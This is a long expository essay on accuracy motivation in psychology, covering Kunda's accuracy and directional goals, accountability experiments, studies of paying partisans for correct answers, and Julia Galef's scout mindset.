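# Accuracy motivation: Kunda's accuracy goals, incentives to be right, and the scout mindset

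## How Kunda thought the wish to be accurate changes reasoning

Accuracy motivation is the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be. Social psychologists use the idea to explain why the same person may weigh evidence carefully on one question and distort it on another. Ziva Kunda gave the idea its best-known form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), and the writer Julia Galef later recast it for general readers as the "scout mindset". Kunda divided the motives that people bring to a judgment into two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whichever it is. Someone with a plane to catch, for example, wants to know which road to the airport is quicker and will happily take either. A person with a directional goal wants one particular answer. For example, a heavy coffee drinker who reads that caffeine damages health would like the report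 to be wrong.

Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for thinking influenced by either accuracy goals or directional goals, so a conscientious juror counts as a motivated reasoner too. Many later writers, including Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, use the phrase only for directional goals.

### Motives or prior beliefs?

When Kunda wrote, psychologists had been arguing since the 1970s over whether wishes affect reasoning. Earlier experiments had found that people credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck, and most researchers had read this as wishful thinking. Critics answered that prior beliefs would produce the same pattern. A student who has passed every previous exam has decent grounds for calling one failure a fluke, whether or not the thought is comforting. Both explanations could fit any given experiment,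 so some theorists judged the question unanswerable. In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins describe an uneasy truce that left the disagreement unresolved.

Kunda thought the debate had lasted partly because researchers hadn't explained how a wish could alter a conclusion. She also had results that prior beliefs don't explain well. In an experiment she published in 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, and among women the difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. In other experiments, people who agreed to argue for a position they disliked came to view it more favourably. A tranquilliser prevented this change, which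 is hard to explain by beliefs alone.

### From a goal to a conclusion

Kunda thought that people begin a judgment by searching their memory. They cannot recall everything they know that bears on a question, so they work from a sample of memories, general beliefs and rules of inference, and their goal influences what they sample. People who want to be accurate draw on the beliefs and procedures that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people who want a particular answer draw on those that seem most likely to yield it. Both then reason from this material in a fairly ordinary way and accept what it supports.

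People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and they give up the conclusion if they cannot, which limits wishful thinking. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led participants to believe either that introverts or that extraverts are more successful. Those told that introverts are more successful recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them faster. But when the experimenters recruited people who were already clearly introverted or extraverted, the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had been told was linked to success. The participants' wishes changed their views of themselves slightly, within the limits set by their memories.

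Kunda tentatively suggested that a wish may make the search for evidence one-sided only by affecting which question people ask. Someone who would like to be extraverted asks "Am I extraverted?", and people who test a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it. If Kunda is right, the search can be one-sided even when people don't want a particular answer. People whom an experimenter merely asked whether they were extraverted also remembered more extraverted behaviour than those asked about introversion. Someone who only wants to be accurate can therefore search in the same one-sided way.

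Kunda thought that people who want to be accurate put more effort into reasoning, attend more closely to relevant information and often use more complex rules. She traced the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who had argued in the 1950s that people stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. Thinking takes effort, and people have reason to put in more of it when a mistake would be serious. In a 1979 experiment consistent with this, participants who believed that a task was important, or who expected to defend their choice to their peers, picked slower and more elaborate decision methods. However, the experimenters had given them a list of methods with the odds of success for each, so the result does not establish that people would find the better method unaided.

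Kunda drew on the work of Arie Kruglanski, whose theory was simpler. In it, people generate hypotheses and check them against evidence until the process "freezes" and they settle on an answer. Fear of invalidity, his name for the worry about being wrong, delays the freezing, while a need for structure, meaning the wish to have an answer, whatever it is, brings it forward. The sequence of thought stays essentially the same, and only its stopping point changes. Kunda accepted that an accuracy goal delays freezing, but added that it may also change the quality of thinking by leading people directly to a better procedure.

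The evidence separates the two views only weakly. *What makes you so sure* (Mayseless and Kruglanski, 1987) gave people an object recognition task and found that those with more fear of invalidity generated more alternative hypotheses, which both the freezing theory and Kunda's theory predict. A 1985 experiment is a better candidate for a change in quality. Women tried to work out which factors governed a man's decisions about whom to date, and those who expected to go out with him used more accurate and more complex methods than the others. Kunda admitted in a footnote that these women may also have been hoping he would like them, which would be a directional goal. Kruglanski later developed his side of the theory into the "need for closure". *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) split this need into an urge to "seize" on an answer quickly and an urge to hold on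 to it.

### What the experiments did

Experimenters create an accuracy goal in the laboratory by making the consequences of being wrong more serious without making any one answer more attractive. They then check whether a familiar bias shrinks. The most common method is accountability, in which participants expect to have to justify their judgment to someone.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel on three biases: giving too much weight to first impressions, using ethnic stereotypes when marking essays, and anchoring, the tendency of a numerical estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. Kunda reports that all three were weaker among people who expected others to evaluate their judgments, and that time pressure made such biases worse. A 1985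 follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the result for first impressions in three more experiments. Some of these varied how much a mistake would harm the person being judged, so the effect does not depend on participants' fear for their own reputation.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, obtained a similar result in 1983 with a simulated murder trial, where accountable participants gave less extra weight to whatever evidence came first. But people who expect questions may just hedge, and hedged answers look less biased. Tetlock's 1985 experiment was a good test of this explanation. Participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and judged what its writer really thought. Some knew that the experimenter had assigned the writer's position. Most people told this still infer that the writer believes the position, which psychologists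 call the fundamental attribution error. Accountable participants largely avoided this error and, as Molden and Higgins describe the result, judged the writer to be neutral. When the writer had been free to choose a side, accountable participants gave judgments as strong as everyone else's. If they had only been hedging, they would have toned down their answers in both cases.

In both of Tetlock's studies, accountability worked only if participants learned of it before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgment, had no effect. Kunda took this as a sign that the motive to be accurate acts while people are taking in information. If participants had only wanted to look good, a late warning should have worked too, since it would have made them just as anxious about appearances.

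Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, varied whether and when participants learned that they would have to justify their responses. Participants saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted their answers to 16 more. One group believed its responses were anonymous, another learned beforehand that it would have to justify them, and a third learned this only after reading the first 16 answers. Participants with advance notice wrote more complex descriptions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and judged more realistically how often they were right than either of the other groups.

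As Kunda acknowledged, most of the evidence in her review that people thought more carefully is indirect, because it rests on their answers being less biased. Tetlock and Kim's experiment is stronger evidence than the others because they also scored what participants wrote, counting the alternatives people considered and the connections they drew.

Later work supports some of these findings better than others. In a chapter on accountability in intelligence analysis, the US National Academies cite a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, alongside Tetlock and Kim's, as evidence that accountability can bring people's confidence closer to how often they are right. It seems less certain that accountability makes them more accurate. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence ratings under some conditions but was unrelated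 to how often they were right.

By the end of the 1990s, researchers had moved from asking whether accountability works to asking when it does. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature to find out when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. The effect depends a good deal on whether people know what their audience thinks. People who don't know have to prepare for objections from any side, but people who know can just move towards the audience's opinion, in which case the experimenter has accidentally given them a directional goal. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical.

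### Why trying to be right can fail

Kunda argued that the wish to be right reduces a bias only if people have a better way of reasoning, regard it as better than the alternatives, and can call it up when they want it. If any of these conditions is missing, they put their extra effort into the wrong procedure. Molden and Higgins add that people also need spare mental capacity. In a 1994 experiment, people who were trying to be accurate fell back on stereotypes once their attention was depleted.

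Trying to be accurate fails most obviously when people do not know the reasoning rule they need. Someone who has never understood why a large sample is more trustworthy than a small one will not work it out by concentrating, and Kunda included errors about sample size among those that asking people to be accurate had not reduced.

People may also prefer the worse method on reflection. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, showed this with the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of a fact that really is informative. They told 160 students that a certain Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grade average. If they felt they had nothing useful to go on, they were to answer 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley. Some students also learned that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had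 never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest at least 80 per cent of raters had called each such detail worthless for the purpose. Other students received further facts that did bear on grades, such as whether Robert found his courses interesting. The distance of the average prediction from 3.0 shows how far students were willing to commit themselves:

| What students learned about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
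|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

When irrelevant details were added, unaccountable students lost a little under half of their confidence in a good clue, while accountable students lost nearly all of it. Caution cannot explain the difference, because accountable students made slightly bolder predictions than the others when they had only the study hours, and clearly bolder ones when additional facts supported them. They were trying to use all the information they had, and Tetlock and Boettger found that they read emotional instability into Robert's short relationships and superficiality into his cheerfulness. Their written impressions were also more complex (2.10 against 1.50 on a seven-point scale),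 which statistically accounted for part of the effect. The results were much the same when these students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

Dilution may not always be a mistake, since in ordinary life people seldom mention a fact unless it is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger raised this question, and pointed to versions of the task with coloured balls in an urn, where there is a definite right answer and dilution is plainly an error. Their experiment had only ten students in each of its sixteen conditions, so the exact sizes in the table are less reliable than the pattern. Still, the style of thinking that had corrected overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's study produced needless doubt in this one.

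In other cases, people can use the better procedure but do not think of it. One example involves hindsight bias, the belief after an event that it was bound to happen. Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that warning people against this bias made no difference, but asking them to explain how the opposite outcome might have come about, which they already knew how to do, reduced it.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found the same thing on a topic about which people had strong opinions. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment had read two studies, one concluding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study that went against it. In the 1984 work, telling people to be objective and unbiased did not reduce this double standard. When the researchers then asked people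 how they would have judged the same study had its results come out the other way, the double standard disappeared. The paper's other experiment tested the technique on how people check their impressions of someone's personality, and the two experiments had 150 participants in all. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that the technique also worked against anchoring, as experts in a real-world setting were less swayed by an anchor after listing arguments against it.

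Kunda was unsure which of her conditions fails in these cases. Either people do not notice that they favour evidence on one side, or they notice and think this is reasonable. The first seems more likely for the capital punishment experiments, because people readily corrected themselves once they were given the right question to consider. Telling people to be objective does not help them in this way if they already feel objective.

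### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Most of the experiments so far gave participants no reason to prefer one answer. Outside the laboratory, people often want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. A student who hears that her university may raise its fees has reason to find out whether the plan is sensible and to hope that it is not. Psychologists had studied such cases by varying whether a proposal would affect the listener. Listeners with something at stake paid closer attention to the quality of the arguments and were more persuaded by strong ones, even when those arguments favoured a policy they disliked. Some researchers concluded that a personal stake makes people impartial.

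Kunda thought this conclusion was premature. A person can rate strong arguments above weak ones and still rate every unwelcome argument too low. To detect this bias, an experimenter has to give the same message to people with opposite wishes, or opposite messages to people with the same wish. Most of these studies had done neither. Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto (1986) came closer by presenting arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. People who cared about the issue thought more about the arguments than people who did not, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing side's arguments were hostile. Kunda called the study only suggestive, because the people who cared more also held more extreme opinions to begin with.

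Kunda also suggested that an accuracy goal might even strengthen a bias when a directional goal accompanies it. Someone for whom a mistake would have serious consequences thinks harder, and may put some of that effort into a better defence of the conclusion they hope for. Most of her colleagues assumed the opposite. In 1990 nobody had seriously tested this by setting the two goals against each other in one experiment. Researchers have since tried, for instance by paying people for correct answers to political questions.

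Hutmacher and colleagues still consider much of this unsettled. They treat accuracy and directional goals as separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both, and reject the view that more of one must mean less of the other. They suspect that directional goals grow stronger the more a belief matters to someone's identity, but they find little research on which motive is at work in a given situation. The dispute of the 1970s also continues, because people mostly want what they already believe to be true. Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the effects of belief and desire by asking participants whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, with its results hidden from some of them. Celniker and Ditto found that belief and desire each contributed to the bias.

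Hutmacher and colleagues report many replications of the basic directional effect, with different methods. They mostly set aside research on situations where the accuracy goal dominates, so these replications are not evidence that the accountability experiments of the 1980s hold up.

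## What happens when people are paid or asked to be accurate

Since 1990, researchers have often used money to give people an accuracy goal that competes with a directional one. They ask factual questions whose answers reflect well on one political party or the other, and offer some participants an accuracy incentive, which is a payment or other reward for correct answers. Then they check whether the incentive brings the answers of the two parties' supporters closer together. If it does, some participants without the incentive may have been giving answers they did not believe, which political scientists call expressive responding, or cheerleading.

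### What a payment can change

Suppose a correct answer earns an amount b and a wrong one loses b. Anna reads a claim that flatters her party. She thinks it is only 20 per cent likely to be true, but she enjoys calling it true. If she does, she will win b one time in five and lose it four times in five, an average loss of 0.6b. Answering "false" would earn her an average of 0.6b. Calling the claim true therefore costs her 1.2b, which is $0.12 when b is $0.10 and $1.80 when b is $1.50. Unless she enjoys it a great deal, the larger payment will stop her. Ben sincerely thinks the same claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, so he expects to earn more by answering "true" whatever b is.

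Payment works less well on people who are unsure. Someone who thinks the claim is 45 per cent likely to be true gives up only 0.2b by calling it true, or two cents at the lower stake, and someone at 50 per cent gives up nothing. An experimenter can address this by also paying for "don't know", because people who are guessing must then turn down a guaranteed payment to give the answer that favours their side.

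Money might also make Ben think harder, remember an inconvenient fact and change his mind. The gap between the parties would then shrink even though nobody had been giving answers they didn't believe to support their party.

### Party gaps on familiar facts

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments sharply reduced such gaps. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the paper's figures in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a post on the blog Bet On It. Paying for correct answers cut the gaps by about 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in the other. When participants could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know, the gaps were about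 80 per cent smaller than without payment. Evidently, many people had been giving answers that suited their party while aware that they didn't know the right ones.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked national samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 questions about matters such as unemployment and the federal debt. They measured bias as the share of answers that erred in favour of a person's own party minus the share that erred against it. Across both surveys, paying $1 or $2 per correct answer reduced this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. In 2008 they also tried an unpaid appeal, which told people that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to be as accurate as they could.

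| 2008 survey | Errors favouring own party (%) | Correct (%) | Errors against own party (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3 | 33.2 | 28.4 | 9.9 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 3.8 |
| Unpaid appeal | 34.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 |

Asking people to be accurate reduced partisan bias about as much as paying them did, but it hardly made them more likely to be right. They made fewer errors that favoured their party and more that went against it. Each group had only 200 to 250 people, so the estimates of these effects are rough.

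Incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics. Among unpaid participants, those who knew more were more biased, and incentives removed this pattern. That would make sense if better-informed partisans knew the unwelcome answer but chose not to give it when unpaid.

Caplan doubts that so many people are insincere. He thinks partisans believe what they say but reason lazily, and think more carefully when mistakes cost them money. Prior and colleagues allow for something similar. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may infer that it is high because a Republican is president, and an incentive may make her notice how weak that inference is. Either more honesty or more effort could shrink the gap between partisans' answers, so these experiments cannot show how much each contributed.

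Caplan also disagrees with Bullock and colleagues about what the results mean for democracy. They concluded that the gulf between the parties may be "more illusory than real". Caplan replied that elections resemble the unpaid condition, because a single vote almost never decides the outcome and a careless voter loses nothing. He is right that paid answers are a poor guide to how people vote. But the difference between paid and unpaid answers still matters to anyone trying to correct false beliefs, since there is little point in teaching people facts they already know.

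### News headlines and unpaid appeals

Researchers extended the method to news in four experiments published in 2023, with 3,364 American participants. In the first, 462 people judged whether 16 headlines were true. Four true and four false headlines suited each party. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. Payment raised the average score from 10.4 correct answers to 11.0 and cut partisan bias by 31 per cent. Bias was measured as the gap between how many headlines people accepted that suited their own party and how many that suited the other. The improvement came mainly from true headlines that suited the other party. Paid participants accepted 52 per cent of these, compared with 38 per cent among unpaid participants.

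When the researchers pooled all four experiments, they found that payment increased belief in all eight true headlines but did not reduce belief in any false one. Without payment, people had rejected some unwelcome news that they could recognise as true when paid to be accurate. Paid participants also spent slightly longer on each headline, which suggests that at least some of the change came from greater effort.

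The second experiment also paid some people to predict which headlines members of their own party would like. The researchers measured truth discernment, the number of true headlines a person rated as true minus the number of false ones. It averaged 2.02 without payment and 3.01 with payment for accuracy, but only 2.42 when people were paid for both accuracy and predictions. Those paid only for predictions scored 1.78, a difference from the unpaid group that could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't quite test Kunda's two goals against each other, because people can predict what their party will like without wanting it to be true, and the extra task may simply have distracted them.

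In the fourth experiment, some participants received no money but read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. They also expected to see their scores. They accepted 44 per cent of the true headlines that suited the other party, against 35 per cent in the control group and 49 per cent among those who were paid. The appeal had no detectable effect on truth discernment or partisan bias overall. The higher acceptance rate helps address the worry that paid participants may just guess what fact-checkers think to collect the money, because these participants had no such incentive.

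Asking people to be accurate has a mixed record when they are forming opinions about policy. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such experiments. Bolsen and colleagues (2014) told some participants that they would have to justify their opinions of an energy law, but this did not change those opinions. Bolsen and Druckman (2015) found that accuracy prompts helped restore support for new technologies among people who had read politicised accounts of the science. Pate and colleagues gave the materials from these and two other studies to ten language models, mostly small or older ones, to see whether the models would respond to the manipulations as people had. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's, and several models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of some comparisons.

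### Claims that people had not seen before

Most of these experiments used facts or stories that had already circulated, so participants may have known the answer and suppressed it. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wanted claims that people could not have looked up or heard debunked. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, shortened each to tweet length and rewrote half to contradict the evidence. Across three studies, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged which messages were true.

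In the first study, paid participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Unpaid participants accepted 68.1 per cent of the true messages that suited their side and 40.0 per cent of those that did not, a gap of 28.2 points (calculated from unrounded figures). Paid participants accepted 65.8 and 46.5 per cent, which reduced the gap by a little under a third, to 19.3 points. For false messages, payment reduced the gap from 25.9 points to 16.6. Across both kinds of message, about 66 per cent of the gap remained.

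The second study raised the stakes to $1.50 either way, and 78 per cent of the gap remained. At these stakes Anna would have to value her cheering at $1.80 a message to keep it up, so cheering is unlikely to explain most of the remaining gap. Participants lost an average of $7.20 in bonuses because of their bias. There is no sign that larger payments work better, but the two studies do not show that they work less well either, because each recruited people from a different website.

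Unsure participants could still have used their politics as a tiebreaker, since this would cost them little money. The third study tested this by letting people rate a message as false at no risk. Under the strictest terms, correctly calling a message true earned $0.50 and wrongly doing so cost $1.50. Someone who only wanted the money should have called a message true only if they thought it more than 75 per cent likely to be true, since at 75 per cent the expected gain and loss are equal. Still, 61 per cent of the gap remained for true messages and 56 per cent for false ones. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistaken answers. Some people probably had been unsure, though, because 75 per cent of the gap for false messages had remained under even terms.

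Stein's team attributed the persistence of the gap to the claims being new. This explanation is less certain than their main result, because they did not test familiar claims alongside the new ones. Payment cut bias by about a third in their first study and by about 30 per cent in the headline experiments, where the stories had already circulated. The economists Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) report in *When Talk Isn't Cheap* that Peterson and Iyengar (2021) also found a reduction of one third on topics such as climate change and gun sales.

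The topic may matter as much as the novelty. In *Do you really believe that?*, Farjam and Bravo (2024) asked 902 Americans whether they agreed with statements about global warming or about race and crime, then paid them up to $2 for accurate estimates of the official figures. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about whether temperatures had risen drastically but gave similar estimates of how much they had risen. On race and crime, both their opinions and their estimates differed. However, the paid question always came second and required a number instead of an opinion, so the money may not explain why the parties' estimates on warming were similar.

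### Why people who want the truth still disagree

If a gap between two sides' answers remains when people are paid to be accurate, both sides probably believe what they say, but their wishes may not have produced those beliefs. For example, two readers might each think a claim 50 per cent likely and then see the same report supporting it. Each should multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The first reader trusts the source and puts the ratio at 4, so her odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The second reader has found that this source tends to publish such reports when they are wrong, and puts the ratio at 0.8, so his odds fall to 0.8 to 1, or 44 per cent.

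Two people who start in agreement, read the same words and end 36 points apart may both want only the truth. If so, paying them to be accurate would change nothing, since each already gives an honest best estimate. Druckman and McGrath (2019) made this argument about climate change, noting that people who distrust climate scientists may discount the scientists' reports without wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) pointed out that experiments on partisans face the old problem of separating motives from prior beliefs, since Democrats and Republicans differ in both.

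The argument does not show that readers are unbiased. A reader may have come to distrust a source because its reports were unwelcome, and an accuracy incentive offered later will not undo that distrust.

Rholes and Wabitsch tried to separate these explanations with forecasts of US inflation, collected before and after the 2024 presidential election. Among participants paid a flat fee, the average forecast by Democrats rose from 1.7 to 11.6 per cent once a Republican was in office, while the average among Republicans fell from 6.0 to minus 2.1 per cent. Other participants could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecasts proved accurate, and this shrank the party gap by about 70 per cent. Everyone also saw the same projections from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Democrats and Republicans on a flat fee revised their forecasts differently in response, but this difference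 largely disappeared among participants paid for accuracy.

These preliminary results suggest that supporters of different parties give a central bank's projections fairly similar weight when accuracy matters to them. Most of the remaining disagreement was among people pessimistic about the economy, and Rholes and Wabitsch attribute it to motivated belief. Pessimistic people may also have had different experiences of prices and jobs, which could explain the disagreement too.

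A more direct test is to change what people want while leaving the evidence alone. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* by asking participants which of two types of pattern they had seen on a screen. On each trial, one type carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in other experiments, a loss of money. Participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, so they gained nothing by answering wrongly. The experimenters varied which pattern was threatening, so prior beliefs about the patterns cannot explain the results. People were consistently worse at recognising a pattern when it meant a possible shock or loss. Wanting to avoid the threat distorted their judgment, especially when the patterns were hard to tell apart.

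### When extra effort helps

Engelmann and colleagues also varied the bonus for correct answers, by a factor of up to 200. In their first three experiments, larger bonuses made people take longer and report more concentration, but they became neither more accurate nor less prone to wishful thinking. Concentrating harder barely improved what people could see in these tasks. The fourth experiment let participants decide how long to study the pattern, so more effort gave them better evidence. Larger bonuses then reduced wishful thinking, specifically among those who used the opportunity and became more accurate. The same idea may explain why earlier studies disagree. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered football fans up to $50, but the fans remained optimistic about their team, perhaps because thinking harder can't reveal the result of a future match. Zimmermann (2020) found that incentives reduced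 bias in what people recalled, and people can search their memories harder.

Effort can fail in the same way when nobody has a preferred answer. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,236 students in Nairobi worked on standard reasoning problems for a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130, the latter more than a typical participant's monthly income. In one problem, a disease affects 10 in 1,000 women. A test detects 8 of those 10, but also gives a positive result for 95 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 103 women who test positive are therefore ill, or about 8 per cent. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

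The students spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems when they could win $130, but performed hardly any better. Between 40 and 90 per cent of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. Performance clearly improved only on a test of questions with a tempting wrong answer, where a second look can be enough, and that gain was small. Enke's team had asked economists and students to predict the results, and they expected the higher stakes to improve performance by about 25 per cent. The results support Kunda's condition that people must already have a better method available, and the incentives were far larger than any used on these problems before.

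Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Motivation Gap*, tested which kind of reward would get people to use reverse image search, which traces where else a picture has appeared online. Roughly 1,420 participants judged social media posts that paired genuine photographs with true or misleading captions. Most first learned how to do the search. Some then earned either money or a profile badge for running the search, and others for judging the post correctly.

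At first, only paying people to check images improved truth discernment, by about 0.3 points on a scale from minus 4 to 4. A week later, with no rewards on offer, that advantage had gone, although this group still expressed the strongest intention to check images in future. People who had earlier received money or badges for correct judgments now did best, scoring about a quarter of a point higher than people who had learned the method without any reward. Qian and colleagues infer that rewards for results build a more lasting skill. Memory could also explain the higher scores, because four of the six posts in the second round were repeats, and the people rewarded for correct judgments had found out immediately whether they were right about them.

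## Galef's scout mindset: from a goal to a habit

In the experiments described so far, someone else set the accuracy goal, by offering money or warning people that they would have to explain themselves, and the goal usually lasted no longer than the task. Julia Galef wants people to adopt the goal themselves and keep it. Galef is a podcast host who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clearer thinking for about a decade. She introduced her idea in a talk, *Why you think you're right* (2016), and developed it in a book, *The Scout Mindset* (2021). In an interview on the Mindscape podcast, *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, she defined the scout mindset as being motivated "to see things as they are and not as you wish they were". A scout may hope to find a bridge across the river but won't draw one on the map unless it is there. The soldier mindset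 is the motivation to defend one's beliefs against evidence that threatens them.

Galef's scout and soldier mindsets correspond to Kunda's accuracy and directional goals. In another interview, *Julia Galef on Scout Mindset (Episode 36)* on Stoa Conversations, Galef said the more official names were "accuracy motivated reasoning" for the scout mindset and "directionally motivated reasoning" for the soldier mindset. But Kunda described a goal that someone has while making a particular judgment, and Galef describes an attitude that people can cultivate over years. Galef thinks everyone is sometimes a scout and sometimes a soldier, depending on the topic, their mood and who they are with, though some people stay scouts where most would turn defensive.

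Galef thinks the scout mindset has to be a general habit because people can't choose when to deceive themselves. Anyone who deliberately chose a comforting falsehood would know it was false. Without the habit, people's unconscious wishes determine when they deceive themselves. She guesses that people are better off with the habit, but admits she can't prove it.

The main example in *Why you think you're right* is the Dreyfus affair. In 1894 French officers decided that Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish colleague, had sold secrets to Germany. When they searched his flat and found nothing, they concluded he had hidden the evidence. Colonel Picquart shared their antisemitism, but he later discovered that the spying had continued after Dreyfus went to prison and that another officer's handwriting was a better match. He spent ten years getting Dreyfus cleared, some of them in prison himself. Picquart had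 evidence that the officers of 1894 lacked, so his superiors are a fairer comparison. They heard the same evidence and suggested that a second spy had learned to copy Dreyfus's handwriting.

Galef once hoped that training in logic and probability would make people more rational, but she changed her mind over several years of watching how she and others reasoned. Research by Yale professor Dan Kahan also casts doubt on that hope. Among Americans who scored low on scientific knowledge and reasoning, liberals and conservatives gave similar answers about climate change, but among the highest scorers they disagreed sharply. A popular explanation is that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. Galef thinks it more likely that people who know more science also follow politics more closely, and so know what their side expects them to think. On either explanation, knowledge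 does not protect people from motivated reasoning.

### What people gain from defending a belief

Galef takes the soldier mindset seriously because it gives people things they need. The designer Andy Matuschak lists six in his notes on her book, *The Scout Mindset*. A belief can provide comfort by keeping unpleasant feelings away, support self-esteem, and raise morale by getting people to attempt something hard. It can also help with persuasion, since people who have convinced themselves find it easier to convince others; with image, by making them look good; and with belonging, by helping them fit into a group.

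For most of these needs, Galef offers a substitute that doesn't require a false belief. She once spent a week telling herself that she didn't need to apologise to a friend, because the friend probably hadn't noticed or had already forgiven her. Then she asked herself how she would apologise if she had to, and once she had thought of an apology she could bear to make, she could see that she owed one. On persuasion and image, she argues that people judge competence mostly by a confident manner, which someone can have while admitting uncertainty. Matuschak finds her weakest on morale. She suggests that seeing the truth can be liberating, but he doubts that this motivates people the way a hopeful illusion does.

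Galef also argues that people overrate what the soldier mindset gives them. Present bias, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, explains why someone who would rather be fit still eats a cupcake, and Galef thinks it affects beliefs too. Thinking "That mistake at work wasn't my fault" is reassuring at once, while the benefit of admitting the mistake and fixing its cause arrives later. If so, people probably deceive themselves too much by their own standards.

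This is an argument from analogy, and it works best when the error eventually harms the believer. It is harder to apply to political beliefs because, as Caplan pointed out, a careless voter loses almost nothing even in the long run. A partisan who prefers a flattering belief may therefore not be overlooking any later harm to herself.

### Does self-deception ever pay?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, asked whether it was just cheerleading for "Team Scout", which is what scouts are supposed to avoid. He thought Galef had a good answer, which is that both mindsets have their uses but people currently rely too much on the soldier mindset. Part of her explanation is that the soldier mindset evolved in small bands with fairly simple problems. Alexander knows and admires Galef, so he isn't a neutral judge, but her interviews support his reading. She told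 Stoa Conversations that Bertrand Russell was wrong to say self-deception is never a good idea, because it depends on how painful the truth is and what one can do about it. Someone who learns on their deathbed that their whole life was a lie might be better off not knowing.

Some readers still thought she was making the stronger claim. In *The Scout Mindset by Julia Galef*, the engineer Boris Smus objected to what he saw as an absolutist position. He distinguishes having accurate beliefs from achieving one's aims, which a false belief could serve. Start-up founders are the usual example, since most start-ups fail and a realistic founder might never begin.

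Galef replies that founders can know the odds and go ahead anyway. Jeff Bezos told early investors in Amazon that they had a 70 per cent chance of losing all their money, and Elon Musk gave SpaceX less than a 10 per cent chance of success. A venture with a one-in-ten chance of returning thirty times the investment returns three times the investment on average, so a founder can think it worthwhile without exaggerating the odds. But these are famous successes, so we cannot tell from them how many overconfident founders also succeeded or how many realistic people never tried. Smus also wonders how accurate Musk was, since Musk gave both SpaceX and Tesla a 10 per cent chance. If those estimates were right and the two outcomes independent, the chance of both companies succeeding was one in a hundred.

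Galef has better evidence on persuasion. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, quotes her account of a study that randomly assigned law students to sides in a mock court case. After reading the materials, the students became confident that their side was right, but the more confident students were less likely to persuade the judge. Galef suggests that they failed to prepare for the other side's arguments. But the researchers did not randomly assign confidence, so weaker students may simply have been more confident.

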